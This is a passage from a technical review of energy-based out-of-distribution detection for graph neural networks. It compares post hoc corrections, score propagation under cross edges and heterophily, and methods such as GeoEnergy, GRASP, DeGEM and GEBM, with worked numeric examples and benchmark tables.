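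Uneven norms also cannot be the whole explanation, because LogitNorm seems to work through uneven norms on images. Their effect depends on whether they differ mainly between ID and OOD inputs or within each group. Wei and colleagues reported average norms for ID and OOD images, but Yang and colleagues do not report them for ID and OOD nodes, so their results do not show which is true of graphs.

Some of the failures may have occurred because networks trained with LogitNorm have difficulty expressing uncertainty. Cora's standard split has only 140 labelled training nodes, and a network can fit nearly all of them, so it seldom has to make uncertain predictions during training. Accuracy on Cora rose by more than four points in two of the three settings. The classifiers for Twitch and ogbn-Arxiv are wrong much more often, and LogitNorm lowered accuracy on both datasets. Twitch has only two classes,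 so every uncertain prediction requires a large logit shift, either positive or negative. If this happened, the loss created the kind of scores that Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid. The mean logits of the German users would show directly whether it did.

Settings chosen for images may have worsened LogitNorm's results. Yang and colleagues used the recommended LogitNorm settings, which came from CIFAR, but tuned the weights of NODESafe's penalties. They define energy without a temperature and do not say whether they lowered the temperature for LogitNorm, as Wei and colleagues did. At temperature 1, short logit vectors would make the score sensitive to small shifts.

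A fairer test would tune $\tau$ on held-out ID nodes from each graph, since a larger value allows less confident predictions. It would also compute energy from the same trained network using the raw logits at temperature 1, the raw logits at a lower temperature, and the normalised logits. If extreme scores are the main problem, propagation should help most with the normalised logits, even if they rank nodes less well before propagation.

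## What can be done to a network that is already trained?

A post hoc correction is easy to try because it needs no new training. It can rescale the final layer's weights, cap the hidden activations, shift the logits, or change how propagation combines scores. GeoEnergy, a method for graphs, rescales the weights and reportedly improves detection, although its score has no upper limit. Simpler corrections, such as caps and medians, stop one extreme neighbour from dominating an average, but they can also discard correct evidence.

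### GeoEnergy and long embeddings

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection*, trace unstable energy scores to the length of node embeddings. An embedding is the vector $h$ that the final layer multiplies by its class weights. Without biases, the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = \|w_c\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_c,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of that class. A node can therefore get a large logit because its embedding points towards a class or because its embedding is long. Wang and colleagues find that energy detectors systematically misclassify OOD nodes with long embeddings. They also find that embeddings of the same class tend to point in similar directions, which they call angular clustering.

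GeoEnergy works on a trained graph network without retraining it. It divides each class's weight vector by its length but leaves the embedding $h$ unchanged. The logits become $\|h\|\cos\theta_c$, where $\theta_c$ is the angle between $h$ and the weight vector of class $c$. The detector then computes the energy from these logits as usual.

The following example has three classes whose weight vectors have lengths 3, 1 and 1.

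| Node | Embedding length | Cosines with the three classes | Score, original weights | Score, unit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 5 | −0.2, 0.9, −0.3 | 4.50 | 4.51 |
| First OOD | 5 | 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 | 6.00 | 2.23 |
| Second OOD | 12 | 0.1, 0.5, −0.3 | 6.09 | 6.01 |

The first OOD node points only weakly towards the first class but gets a high score because that class's weight vector is long, which unit weights correct. The second OOD node has a high score because its embedding is long, so unit weights barely change it, and it still scores higher than the ID node. GeoEnergy's formula therefore still depends on embedding length, which is the cause of the problem according to its own diagnosis.

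If all the weight vectors already have the same length, GeoEnergy is equivalent to a change of temperature. If that length is 3, for example, normalising the vectors divides every logit by 3, and the resulting scores rank nodes exactly as energy at temperature 3 does. Propagation preserves a common scale factor, so the two rankings still match afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature made detection worse on images, so GeoEnergy's gains probably depend on unequal weight lengths, unless graphs respond to temperature differently.

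Normalising the weights doesn't remove logit shift either. The mean logit becomes the dot product of the embedding and the average unit weight vector, and that average is zero only if the vectors cancel out. If all the weight vectors share a component, it would still raise or lower all of a node's logits together.

### What its gains imply about unbounded scores

Wang and colleagues report that GeoEnergy consistently improves detection and makes confidence more reliable across several benchmarks and kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues argue that unbounded scores and logit shifts severely limit detection when nodes' scores are averaged. With unit-length class weights and no biases, a node's score lies between $\log C - \|h\|$ and $\log C + \|h\|$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $h$ is the node's embedding, but nothing limits $\|h\|$. If the embedding grows without changing direction,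 and its cosine with at least one class's weight vector is positive, the score eventually rises without limit.

GeoEnergy's gains therefore cannot come from a guaranteed bound. They show that at least some energy detectors on graphs make mistakes that a better arrangement of the logits can fix, which weakens the claim that the missing bound is the root cause. Extreme scores could still harm detection, since rescaling the weights may remove many of them in practice, as it did for the first OOD node above, and a bound might improve detection further.

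Long embeddings also raise a score differently from a logit shift, because they widen the gaps between the classes' logits as well. With unit weights, the second OOD node has a mean logit of only 1.2, and the KL term contributes about 3.7 to its score of 6.01.

GeoEnergy keeps the embedding length, which may still be sensible. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on images, ID inputs had longer logit vectors than OOD inputs, so length helped to distinguish them. On a graph, length also reflects how well connected a node is. Dividing each embedding by its length would bound the score tightly, but it would remove both this evidence and the effect of node degree.

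Using the new logits to classify nodes as well could change some predictions. If a node has cosines of 0.35 and 0.7 with the first two classes, the first class has the larger logit under the original weights (3 × 0.35 = 1.05 against 0.7), but the second has the larger logit under unit weights. A detector can avoid this by using the rescaled weights only for the energy score and the original weights for classification.

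### Capping the hidden activations

ReAct limits long embeddings more directly. Sun and colleagues proposed it for images in 2021, on the argument that an OOD image can activate a few hidden units far more strongly than ID images usually do. ReAct replaces each activation $h_j$ in the last hidden layer by

$$\tilde h_j = \min(h_j, c),$$

where $c$ is a high percentile of the activations on ID data. The final layer then computes logits from the capped activations, and the detector turns those into an energy score.

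Suppose three hidden units contribute to a class's logit with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. An ID image with activations (4, 2, 3) gets a logit of 3.7, and an OOD image with activations (1, 20, 0) gets 8.5. Capping each activation at 5 leaves the ID logit unchanged and lowers the OOD logit to 2.5. But some ID images may also produce one very strong activation. The same cap lowers the logit of an ID image with activations (0, 12, 1) from 5.1 to 2.3, which is below the OOD image's 2.5.

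Unlike GeoEnergy, ReAct bounds the score. If the activations come from a ReLU, each lies between 0 and $c$ after capping, so each logit is bounded above and below. The two methods could also be combined. Capping 64 such activations at 1 limits the embedding's length to 8, so with weight vectors of length 1, no biases and seven classes, the negative energy score could not exceed about 9.95.

In a graph convolutional network, the effect of the cap depends on whether it is applied before or after the final layer adds up neighbouring vectors. The weights in this sum can total more than one. In the earlier example of a hub with 99 neighbours, the weighted sum was almost five times as long as each neighbour's vector, so if every activation is capped at 4 before the sum, the hub's activations can still reach about 19.8. Capping after the sum would limit every node's activations to 4, whatever its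 degree, but would also remove more of the difference between hubs and other nodes.

Activation capping doesn't reliably beat plain energy, even on images. In the ImageNet-200 tests described earlier, ReAct's near-OOD AUROC on ordinarily trained networks was 81.87%, compared with 82.50% for plain energy. The difference is small, and near-OOD tests include only images that are hard to distinguish from the ID classes, which may produce unusually large activations less often.

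### What post hoc methods cannot recover

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a benchmark on crystalline materials, tested capping on graph networks, but without energy scores. It applied 15 post hoc detectors to the embeddings of networks trained to predict physical properties such as refractive index. The OOD groups were chemical families, such as nitrides, or crystal types, such as cubic crystals. Each material is a separate graph of atoms, so nothing propagated between test inputs.

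Across 264 combinations of task, network and OOD group, ReAct followed by a Mahalanobis-style distance had a mean AUROC of 51.2%, compared with 51.3% for a Mahalanobis-style detector without ReAct's cap. The best detector, based on the angle to the nearest training example, reached only 53.1%, and embedding length averaged 50.0%, which is chance level. ASH, which did very well on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, reached 51.6% when combined with a nearest-neighbour distance.

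These results provide little evidence about whether capping would help a node classifier, because the networks predict numbers and have no class logits. They do show when any post hoc detector is likely to fail. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on embeddings labelled as ID or OOD. A probe indicates how much information an embedding contains about OOD status, but it is not a usable detector because it needs OOD labels.

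On two of the five tasks, refractive index and shear modulus, a linear probe reached a mean AUROC of about 60%, compared with about 52% for the average detector. Better detectors could improve on those tasks, though the best existing one was already within 3 to 4 points of the probe. On the other three tasks, the probe was at chance too, even when the chemical compositions of the ID and OOD materials differed substantially. This suggests that the networks had discarded the difference during training.

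Yu and colleagues suggest a physical reason. Refractive index depends strongly on composition, so keeping chemical detail helps a network predict it. Predicting bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, may require only coarser information, such as density and average bond stiffness.

In 111 of the 264 settings, the networks' prediction error was no larger on OOD materials than on ID ones. In the other settings, distance-based detectors generally performed better when the gap in error was larger.

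If a node classifier has also discarded the information that makes an OOD node unusual, capping its activations or rescaling its class weights is unlikely to recover it. Propagation may still help because it also uses the scores of neighbouring nodes, which can carry evidence that the node's own embedding lacks.

### Subtracting the mean logit

The simplest remedy for logit shift is to subtract each node's mean logit before computing the energy:

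$$S_{\text{centred}} = -E(z) - \bar z.$$

By the earlier identity, this leaves $\log C$ plus the KL term, which depends only on the class probabilities. Subtracting the final layer's average weight vector from each class's weight vector, and its average bias from each class's bias, once after training gives the same result. Neither version changes the predicted class or its softmax confidence.

Centring removes useful shifts in the logits as well as harmful ones. Suppose an ID node has logits (4, 1, 1) and an OOD node has (9, 6, 6). Their scores are 4.095 and 9.095, so the OOD node wrongly scores higher, and centring changes both scores to 2.095. If the OOD node instead has logits (0, −3, −3), perhaps because the network detects little evidence for any class, its score of 0.095 is correctly below the ID node's. Centring again makes the two scores equal, so the detector can no longer tell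 the nodes apart.

With two classes, as on Twitch, centring makes energy equivalent to softmax confidence for nodes judged singly. If the logits differ by $\delta$, the centred score is

$$\log\big(e^{\delta/2} + e^{-\delta/2}\big),$$

which rises with the size of $\delta$, just as the larger class probability does. Any difference between the rankings of energy and softmax confidence on Twitch must therefore come from the mean logit. This makes Twitch a good place to measure whether logit shift helps or harms. Propagation could still separate the two scores, because softmax confidence has an upper limit of one and the centred score has no limit.

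Centring therefore doesn't stop confident mistakes from spreading. The logits (40, 10, 10) become (20, −10, −10), which still give a score of 20. In the GeoEnergy example, subtracting the mean logits after normalising the weights would leave the long OOD node at 4.81 and the ID node at 3.84.

### Capping scores before averaging

A cap limits extreme scores, whatever caused them. In the earlier example, an OOD node scores 2 and its neighbours score 2, 3, 2 and 30. Propagation raises the node's score to 5.625, above the threshold of 5. With a cap of 12, the neighbours' mean falls from 9.25 to 4.75, so the node's score becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.75 = 3.375 and the detector rejects it.

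Extremely low scores also need a floor. In the earlier example, an ID node scored 8 and had neighbours at 8, 7, 8 and −20, which lowered its combined score to 4.375. A floor of 0 raises the combined score to 6.875, and the detector accepts the node.

Setting the cap involves a compromise. Suppose a node and all but one of its $d$ neighbours score $s$, the remaining neighbour is at the cap $\kappa$, and the threshold is $\gamma$. One round of propagation keeps the node below the threshold only if

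$$\kappa < s + \frac{d(\gamma - s)}{1-\alpha}.$$

For $s = 2$, $\gamma = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the cap must be below 26 if the node has four neighbours, but below 8 if it has only one. A cap of 12 is therefore too high for nodes with a single neighbour. A cap just below 8 is low enough, but if many ID nodes score between 8 and 12, it gives all of those nodes the same score.

One could set the cap at, for example, the 99th percentile of scores on held-out ID nodes, which requires no OOD data. This limits how many ID scores change, but doesn't guarantee that the cap is low enough to protect nodes with few neighbours.

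### When a high score is correct

A cap can also remove true evidence. For example, an ID node might have a low score of 3 and neighbours at 3, 4, 3 and 30. This time the neighbour at 30 is also ID, so its high score is correct. Ordinary propagation gives the node 6.5, and the detector accepts it. With a cap of 12 the node gets 4.25, and the detector rejects it.

Replacing the neighbours' mean with their median has the same effect. The first OOD node's neighbours have a median of 2.5, which gives it a combined score of 2.25, safely below the threshold. For the ID node, the median is 3.5 and the combined score is only 3.25. The table adds a second OOD node with no extreme neighbours.

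| Node and its score | Neighbours' scores | Mean | Mean with a cap of 12 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OOD, 2 | 2, 3, 2, 30 | 5.625 | 3.375 | 2.25 |
| ID, 3 | 3, 4, 3, 30 | 6.5 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Second OOD, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

At a threshold of 5, ordinary propagation wrongly accepts the first OOD node. The cap and the median both reject it, but they also reject the ID node.

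Lowering the threshold cannot repair the loss, because the ID node now scores below the second OOD node. With either correction, AUROC for these three nodes falls from 100% to 50%. Ordinary propagation had ranked them correctly, and raising its threshold from 5 to 6 would have separated the ID node from both OOD nodes.

A detector cannot use the scores alone to distinguish a neighbour whose score of 30 is warranted from one whose score is not. Whether capping the scores helps overall depends on how often extreme scores belong to each kind of node and how many of those nodes' neighbours are of the same kind.

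### Squashing scores

Squashing replaces the sharp cap with a smooth function, so high scores keep their order but move closer together. With $s/(1+|s|)$, a score of 12 becomes 0.92 and a score of 30 becomes 0.97. Squashing the scores in the table before averaging gives about 0.71 for the first OOD node, 0.78 for the ID node and 0.82 for the second OOD node, the same order as with the cap.

This function also depends on the level of the scores, which training does not determine. Before squashing, the distance from 2 to 30 is 28 times the distance from 2 to 3, and squashing reduces that ratio to about 3.6. If a network adds 100 to every logit, the ratio after squashing is about 22, so an extreme neighbour regains most of its influence. The same shift would not harm ordinary propagation.

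A detector should therefore centre and rescale the scores before squashing them, for example by subtracting the median of held-out in-distribution scores and dividing by their spread. Replacing the scores with ranks avoids the problem, but a node's rank depends on which other nodes are in the test set.

### Medians and trimmed means

Using a median avoids having to choose a cap, and with many neighbours, several extreme scores can have little effect on the result. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With four neighbours, dropping one score at each end gives the median.

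Neither method protects nodes with only one or two neighbours, which need protection most. With one neighbour, the median is that neighbour's score, and with two, it is the same as the mean. Capping the scores still works in both cases if the cap is low enough.

When errors are ordinary, using a median instead of the neighbours' mean lowers AUROC only slightly. In the earlier model with four neighbours and independent bell-shaped errors, AUROC after one round of propagation is 84.7% with the median and 85.1% with the mean. The median's disadvantage grows with the number of neighbours, and for a very large neighbourhood it needs about 57% more neighbours to be as precise as the mean.

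Using the median helps more when some scores are extreme. When a random 1% of OOD nodes had extremely high scores, AUROC was about 81% after ordinary propagation and about 83.5% with the median. The median does better because a single extreme neighbour can no longer raise a node's score above those of all the ID nodes. In the model, extreme scores occur only on OOD nodes, so it leaves out the true evidence that a median would discard.

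RAGNOR (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025, *Refining Norms*) is a graph method that uses medians, but it works on the lengths of embeddings instead of energy scores. It first puts the lengths on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then takes medians of neighbouring values, so that a few anomalous neighbours cannot distort the result, and blends in information from nodes several edges away. This blending is meant to help nodes with few neighbours, for which a median over immediate neighbours offers little protection.

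Gu and colleagues report detection at least as good as that of competing methods, without retraining the network. This is encouraging for the use of medians but doesn't establish that they would improve GNNSafe. As Cai and colleagues describe it, RAGNOR measures how far a node deviates from the median of its neighbourhood and treats a large deviation as a sign that the node may be out-of-distribution. GNNSafe instead reduces differences between neighbours by moving each node's score towards its neighbours' scores.

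### Giving similar neighbours more weight

Another way to limit an extreme neighbour's influence is to give it less weight. Cai and colleagues describe two such methods, EDBD and EPGNN. EDBD gives more weight to neighbours with similar energies and adjusts how strongly a node draws on its neighbourhood. EPGNN also reduces the transfer between nodes with dissimilar energies, but it trains an additional component to evaluate them.

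In a simple version, a neighbour's weight shrinks by a factor of $e$ for each point of difference from the node's own score, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The OOD node with neighbours at 2, 3, 2 and 30 then ends with a score of about 2.08, because the neighbour at 30 has almost no weight.

The same rule can preserve an error. Suppose the network wrongly gives an ID node a score of 2. Three of its neighbours are ID, with scores of 6, 5 and 6, and the fourth is OOD, with a score of 2. Ordinary propagation raises the node's score to 3.375, and a median raises it to 3.75. The similarity weights raise it only to about 2.14, because the OOD neighbour, whose score matches the node's wrong score, outweighs the three ID neighbours.

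## When is the graph, rather than the score, the cause of failure?

Propagation can cause detection errors even when the scores are correct, because a cross edge joins an ID node to an OOD node and propagation mixes their scores, however moderate they are. This mixing is a rival explanation for failures that Yang and colleagues attribute to extreme values. It fits several experiments well, but some of GNNSafe's worst results come from tests without any cross edges.

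Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 10 and the detector accepts nodes that score at least 5. An OOD node scores 4. Three of its neighbours are ID, with scores of 8, 8 and 7, and the fourth is OOD, with a score of 3. Without propagation, the detector classifies all five nodes correctly. But the neighbours' mean score is 6.5, so one round of propagation with $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the node's score to 5.25, and the detector accepts it.

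The corrections for extreme scores don't help here. Capping scores at 8 changes nothing, and using the neighbours' median of 7.5 raises the node's score even further, to 5.75. Cross edges also harm ID nodes. If an ID node scores 6 and its neighbours score 7, 3, 3 and 2, its new score is 4.875, and the detector rejects it.

### How many cross edges can averaging tolerate?

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem with a random graph in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Two nodes of the same kind (both ID or both OOD) share an edge with probability $\eta_{\text{intra}}$, and an ID node and an OOD node share one with probability $\eta_{\text{inter}}$. If ID nodes start with the higher mean score and $\eta_{\text{intra}} - \eta_{\text{inter}}$ exceeds $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of test nodes in each group, propagation is unlikely to shrink the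 gap between the group means by much. This guarantee weakens as the sum of the squared scores grows, so extreme scores matter here too.

The theorem adds up the neighbours' scores, whereas GNNSafe averages them. With 1,000 nodes in each group and probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, a node has about six neighbours of its own kind and two of the other. Adding their scores multiplies the expected gap by 4, but averaging them halves it. If a share $q$ of every node's edges are cross edges, one round of GNNSafe's propagation multiplies the gap by

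$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-2q) = 1 - 2q(1-\alpha),$$

which is $1 - q$ when $\alpha = 0.5$.

Averaging can still help, because it also shrinks random errors. In the earlier model with four neighbours per node and independent bell-shaped errors, AUROC is 72% before propagation. Adding cross edges gives the following values, in per cent.

| Cross edges per node, out of four | AUROC after one round | AUROC after two rounds |
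|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1 | 92.6 |
| 1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 69.9 | 64.1 |
| 3 | 60.3 | 53.6 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

One cross edge per node reduces the benefit of propagation, and two turn it into a loss. The second round, which GNNSafe uses by default, makes that loss worse.

### Adding edges between training nodes

Nobody can simply delete the cross edges, because the detector doesn't know which test nodes are OOD. The method that Ma and colleagues propose, GRASP, instead adds edges between training nodes, all of which are ID. It takes the 5% of test nodes with the highest softmax confidence as probable ID nodes and the 5% with the lowest as probable OOD nodes. It then gives each training node $i$ the score

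$$h(i) = \frac{\text{edges from } i \text{ to probable ID nodes}}{\text{edges from } i \text{ to probable OOD nodes} + 1}.$$

GRASP adds an edge between every pair of training nodes in the top half of this ranking, then runs eight rounds of propagation on the enlarged graph. By default, it propagates softmax confidence instead of energy.

The new edges affect test nodes because scores travel more than one step. A test node next to one of the chosen training nodes receives scores from the whole chosen group in two steps. If the group has more edges to ID test nodes than to OOD ones, the ID nodes' scores increase more. Ma and colleagues prove this for sums of non-negative scores, a condition that softmax confidence always meets but the negative energy score may not, because it can fall below zero.

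Much of GRASP's gain comes from linking ID nodes, even when they are chosen at random. Ordinary propagation of softmax confidence has a mean AUROC of 73.4% over five small graphs. Linking a random half of the training nodes raises it to 81.2%, and linking the nodes GRASP selects raises it to 85.2%. Adding edges among the probable ID and OOD test nodes instead gives only 65.9%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to wrong guesses that reinforce themselves.

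GRASP was tested on ten graphs, where the OOD nodes came from classes left out of training. A graph is homophilic if linked nodes usually share a class and heterophilic if they usually don't. The values are AUROC in per cent.

| Graph | Type | Plain energy | GNNSafe | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Homophilic | 85.47 | 87.52 | 93.50 |
| Amazon-Photo | Homophilic | 90.28 | 96.27 | 96.68 |
| Coauthor-CS | Homophilic | 95.67 | 95.82 | 97.75 |
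| Reddit2 | Homophilic | 44.13 | 31.99 | 98.50 |
| ogbn-products | Homophilic | 68.13 | 85.66 | 93.79 |
| Chameleon | Heterophilic | 59.20 | 50.42 | 76.93 |
| Squirrel | Heterophilic | 45.07 | 35.88 | 61.09 |
| arXiv-year | Heterophilic | 51.35 | 35.30 | 81.24 |
| Snap-patents | Heterophilic | 46.03 | 27.35 | 72.13 |
| Wiki | Heterophilic | 29.02 | 60.32 | 77.97 |

This version of Cora has about 19,000 papers, so the match between its GNNSafe result and the structure-manipulation result of Wu and colleagues (both 87.52%) is presumably a coincidence. GRASP's FPR95 remains high, averaging 40.88% on the five smaller graphs (Cora, Amazon-Photo, Coauthor-CS, Chameleon and Squirrel) and 49.96% on the other five.

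GNNSafe hurt detection on four of the five heterophilic graphs, as the cross-edge explanation predicts. Wiki and Reddit2 are exceptions. On Reddit2, detection got worse even though linked nodes usually share a class. Plain energy already ranked most pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution nodes there in the wrong order, and averaging energy across linked nodes can make that worse.

### Do bounded scores avoid the problem?

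If the lack of bounds were the main problem, propagation should degrade softmax confidence, which cannot exceed one, much less than it degrades energy. Ma and colleagues propagated both scores from the same trained networks. The table gives AUROC in per cent before and after ordinary propagation.

| Graph | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.56 → 88.02 | 85.47 → 87.52 |
| Amazon-Photo | 89.34 → 95.32 | 90.28 → 96.27 |
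| Coauthor-CS | 94.34 → 97.15 | 95.67 → 95.82 |
| Chameleon | 57.96 → 50.35 | 59.20 → 50.42 |
| Squirrel | 48.51 → 36.21 | 45.07 → 36.49 |

On Chameleon and Squirrel, softmax confidence, which is bounded, failed about as badly as energy, which is unbounded. This is strong evidence that the graph was the main cause there. On Cora and Coauthor-CS, averaging improved softmax confidence by 1.4 and 2.7 points more than it improved energy, so extreme energies may have hurt detection on those graphs. GRASP also worked better with softmax confidence (mean AUROC 85.2%) than with energy (80.8%).

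Results for individual OOD nodes give more direct evidence. On Snap-patents, propagating softmax confidence raised detection accuracy from 61.49% to 64.12% for OOD nodes with edges inside their own group, but lowered it from 5.76% to 0.37% for those on cross edges. On arXiv-year, accuracy rose from 60.18% to 62.93% for OOD nodes with edges inside their own group and fell from 8.34% to 4.27% for those on cross edges. On Amazon-Photo, however, accuracy for OOD nodes on cross edges rose from 57.82% to 68.58%, perhaps because most of their other neighbours were also OOD.

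### Why are heterophilic graphs hard for GNNSafe?

Heterophily, where nodes mostly link to nodes of other classes, breaks GNNSafe's assumption when the OOD nodes come from left-out classes, because many edges then connect ID and OOD nodes. Heterophily alone doesn't break it, since an edge between two known classes is not a cross edge. Heterophily also weakens the classifier, because a graph convolutional network mixes the features of neighbours from different classes. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, GNNSafe's classifier labelled only 35% to 43% of nodes correctly.

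Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs*, compared plain energy and GNNSafe on three heterophilic graphs, Chameleon, Actor and Cornell. They created OOD nodes in the same three ways as Wu and colleagues. The table shows the methods' AUROCs in per cent, averaged over the three graphs.

| Setting | Cross edges | Plain energy | GNNSafe |
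|---|---|---|---|
| Structure manipulation | None | 79.8 | 46.9 |
| Feature interpolation | None | 68.7 | 61.4 |
| Left-out labels | Yes | 61.5 | 57.3 |

The only setting with cross edges had the smallest loss, but it also started from the lowest AUROC. On Chameleon, its AUROC fell from 59.92% to 52.18%, which agrees closely with the result of Ma and colleagues. With structure manipulation, where the OOD nodes were in a separate graph, AUROC on Chameleon fell from 91.94% to 34.36%, so cross edges cannot explain that drop.

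Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to propagation's reliance on homophily. But a few ID hubs with very low scores, or OOD hubs with very high ones, could also reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example with two stars. Extreme scores might therefore explain the largest loss on a heterophilic graph. The loss could also reflect differences between networks, because they tuned each method separately.

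Another experiment varied homophily on artificial versions of Cora, using feature interpolation. As the share of edges within a class fell from 100% to zero, GNNSafe's AUROC dropped from 79.12% to 69.02%. Again there were no cross edges. Without results for plain energy, we can't tell how much of the drop came from propagation and how much from a weaker classifier.

### Replacing both the score and the averaging

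Chen and colleagues propose DeGEM, which uses a graph encoder to turn each node's features and surroundings into a vector $h$. The encoder learns partly from classification and partly by distinguishing the real graph from a copy with the nodes' features shuffled. A second, smaller network then turns $h$ into an energy $f(h)$. DeGEM does not compute energy from the logits or propagate scores.

This second network learns which vectors are common by lowering the energy of real nodes' vectors $h_i$ and raising that of artificial vectors $\tilde h_j$. DeGEM generates the artificial vectors in twenty small, slightly random steps towards lower energy, much as Grathwohl and colleagues generated images. Working with vectors avoids having to generate new edges. The loss is

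$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(h_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j f(\tilde h_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(h_i)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j f(\tilde h_j)^2,$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of real and artificial vectors. The squared terms penalise large energies. Without them, Chen and colleagues explain, the difference between real and artificial energies could stay the same while their values drifted to unstable levels. DeGEM thus removes averaging and restrains extreme scores at the same time, so its success doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

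Without OOD exposure, DeGEM's mean AUROC was 97.55% on heterophilic graphs, compared with 70.01% for plain energy and 55.23% for GNNSafe. On homophilic graphs, DeGEM reached 97.08%, compared with 88.73% for GNNSafe.

On four graphs, training an explicit energy model alone gave a mean AUROC of 72.24%, below the 76.87% of plain classifier energy. Adding the comparison with shuffled features raised this to 87.82%, and an encoder that combined information from up to five edges away raised it to 95.55%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on better node vectors. Chen and colleagues do not report DeGEM's energies after propagation, so it is unclear whether averaging still harms a detector whose individual scores are good.

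Twitch is useful for comparing the explanations because it has no cross edges. DeGEM's AUROC was 94.83% on the Spanish graph, 97.36% on the French and 94.76% on the Russian. NODESafe kept propagation and did about as well on the Spanish and French graphs by evening out the logits. Both results suggest that the original problem on Twitch was the scores rather than the links between nodes. Results also vary a lot between training set-ups. Plain energy reached 58.42% on the Spanish graph in Chen and colleagues' runs but 38.80% in Wu and colleagues' runs.

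### Combining energies from several levels

Propagation replaces a node's own evidence with a mixture that includes its neighbors' evidence, but a detector can keep both. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) introduces GEBM, a post hoc method that computes three energies for each node. All three start from logits that the trained network produces with the edges removed, so each node's logits depend only on its own features.

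- The independent energy uses the node's own logits.
- The local energy averages logits over the neighbourhood and then computes the energy.
- The group energy computes each node's energy first and then averages, in the same order as GNNSafe.

When neighbours disagree, it matters whether their logits are averaged before or after the energy is computed. If two neighbours have logits (6, 0) and (0, 6), each has a negative energy score of about 6.0, and so does their average. Averaging the logits first gives (3, 3) and a score of only 3.7, which reveals the disagreement that averaging the scores hides. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping* uses the turbulence in a node's neighbourhood as the detection score itself.

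GEBM combines its three energies with a smoothed maximum,

$$E_{\text{GEBM}} = \log\big(e^{E_{\text{ind}}} + e^{E_{\text{local}}} + e^{E_{\text{group}}}\big),$$

so a node looks unfamiliar if any one of them is high. In the first example of this section, the OOD node's own energy of −4 would keep the combined energy above −4, and the detector would still reject it. The ID node with three OOD neighbours would get no such protection, because the maximum follows their bad influence. The group energy also adds little to the combination. If the averaging weights sum to one, the local energy is never lower than the group energy, so including the latter can raise the result by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

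Fuchsgruber and colleagues removed the OOD nodes from the graph during training and put them back for testing. In two of their tests, they chose nodes at random and replaced their features with either random words or Gaussian noise. Most neighbours of such a node are probably ID. The table compares AUROC (in per cent) on these tests with AUROC on left-out classes. CoraML is a related citation graph.

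| Test | Plain energy | GNNSafe | GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML, left-out classes | 89.9 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| CoraML, random words | 58.6 | 53.4 | 94.5 |
| CoraML, noise | 25.7 | 35.3 | 86.4 |
| Coauthor-CS, left-out classes | 89.9 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Coauthor-CS, random words | 71.6 | 63.0 | 99.5 |
| Coauthor-CS, noise | 28.8 | 36.9 | 90.0 |

When OOD nodes were placed at random, averaging scores over neighbours moved AUROC towards 50%, whether it started above or below. This is expected, because averaging mixes scores across edges between in-distribution and OOD nodes. Averaging helped when the OOD nodes came from left-out classes, which tend to form clusters in homophilic graphs.

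Plain energy did worse than guessing on noise because a network can produce very large logits far from the training data. Such logits can also make the total of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs infinite, so the energy does not define a proper density. Fuchsgruber and colleagues estimate that for a piecewise linear network with $C$ classes and $L'$ regions that extend to infinity, the probability of a finite total is $(1/2)^{CL'}$, assuming random weight directions. With three classes and ten such regions, the probability is about one in a billion.

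Their remedy adds a penalty to each class's energy, based on a bell curve fitted to the training nodes of that class:

$$\hat E(x, y) = E(x, y) - \gamma \log \mathcal{N}\big(f(x)_y \mid \mu_y, \Sigma_y\big).$$

Here $f(x)_y$ is the logit of class $y$, $\mu_y$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the curve's mean and variance, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the logit's distance from the mean, so it eventually outweighs the logit itself. Extreme logits then make a node look less familiar instead of more.

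The penalty does not always produce a proper density, although Fuchsgruber and colleagues state a theorem that it does. Suppose every logit depends on two features only through their difference. Increasing both features equally changes neither the logits nor the penalty, so the energy stays constant and the unnormalized density has an infinite total. Any linear classifier with more features than classes has directions in which this happens. The penalty can still improve the ranking, since it raises the energy in most directions. If the features can only be 0 or 1, the total is finite even without the penalty.

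GEBM had the best average rank on all eight datasets tested, but the datasets were all homophilic. Fuchsgruber and colleagues warn that on heterophilic graphs its averaging would give ordinary in-distribution nodes high energies.

### Graphs with several types of node

Some graphs contain several kinds of node, such as authors, papers and conferences, and only some of their connections carry useful evidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Heterogeneous Graphs via Energy Propagation*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propagate energy along meta-paths, which are routes through specified types of node. For example, author–paper–author links co-authors, and author–paper–conference–paper–author links people who published at the same conference. Their method runs GNNSafe's propagation separately for each meta-path and averages the results.

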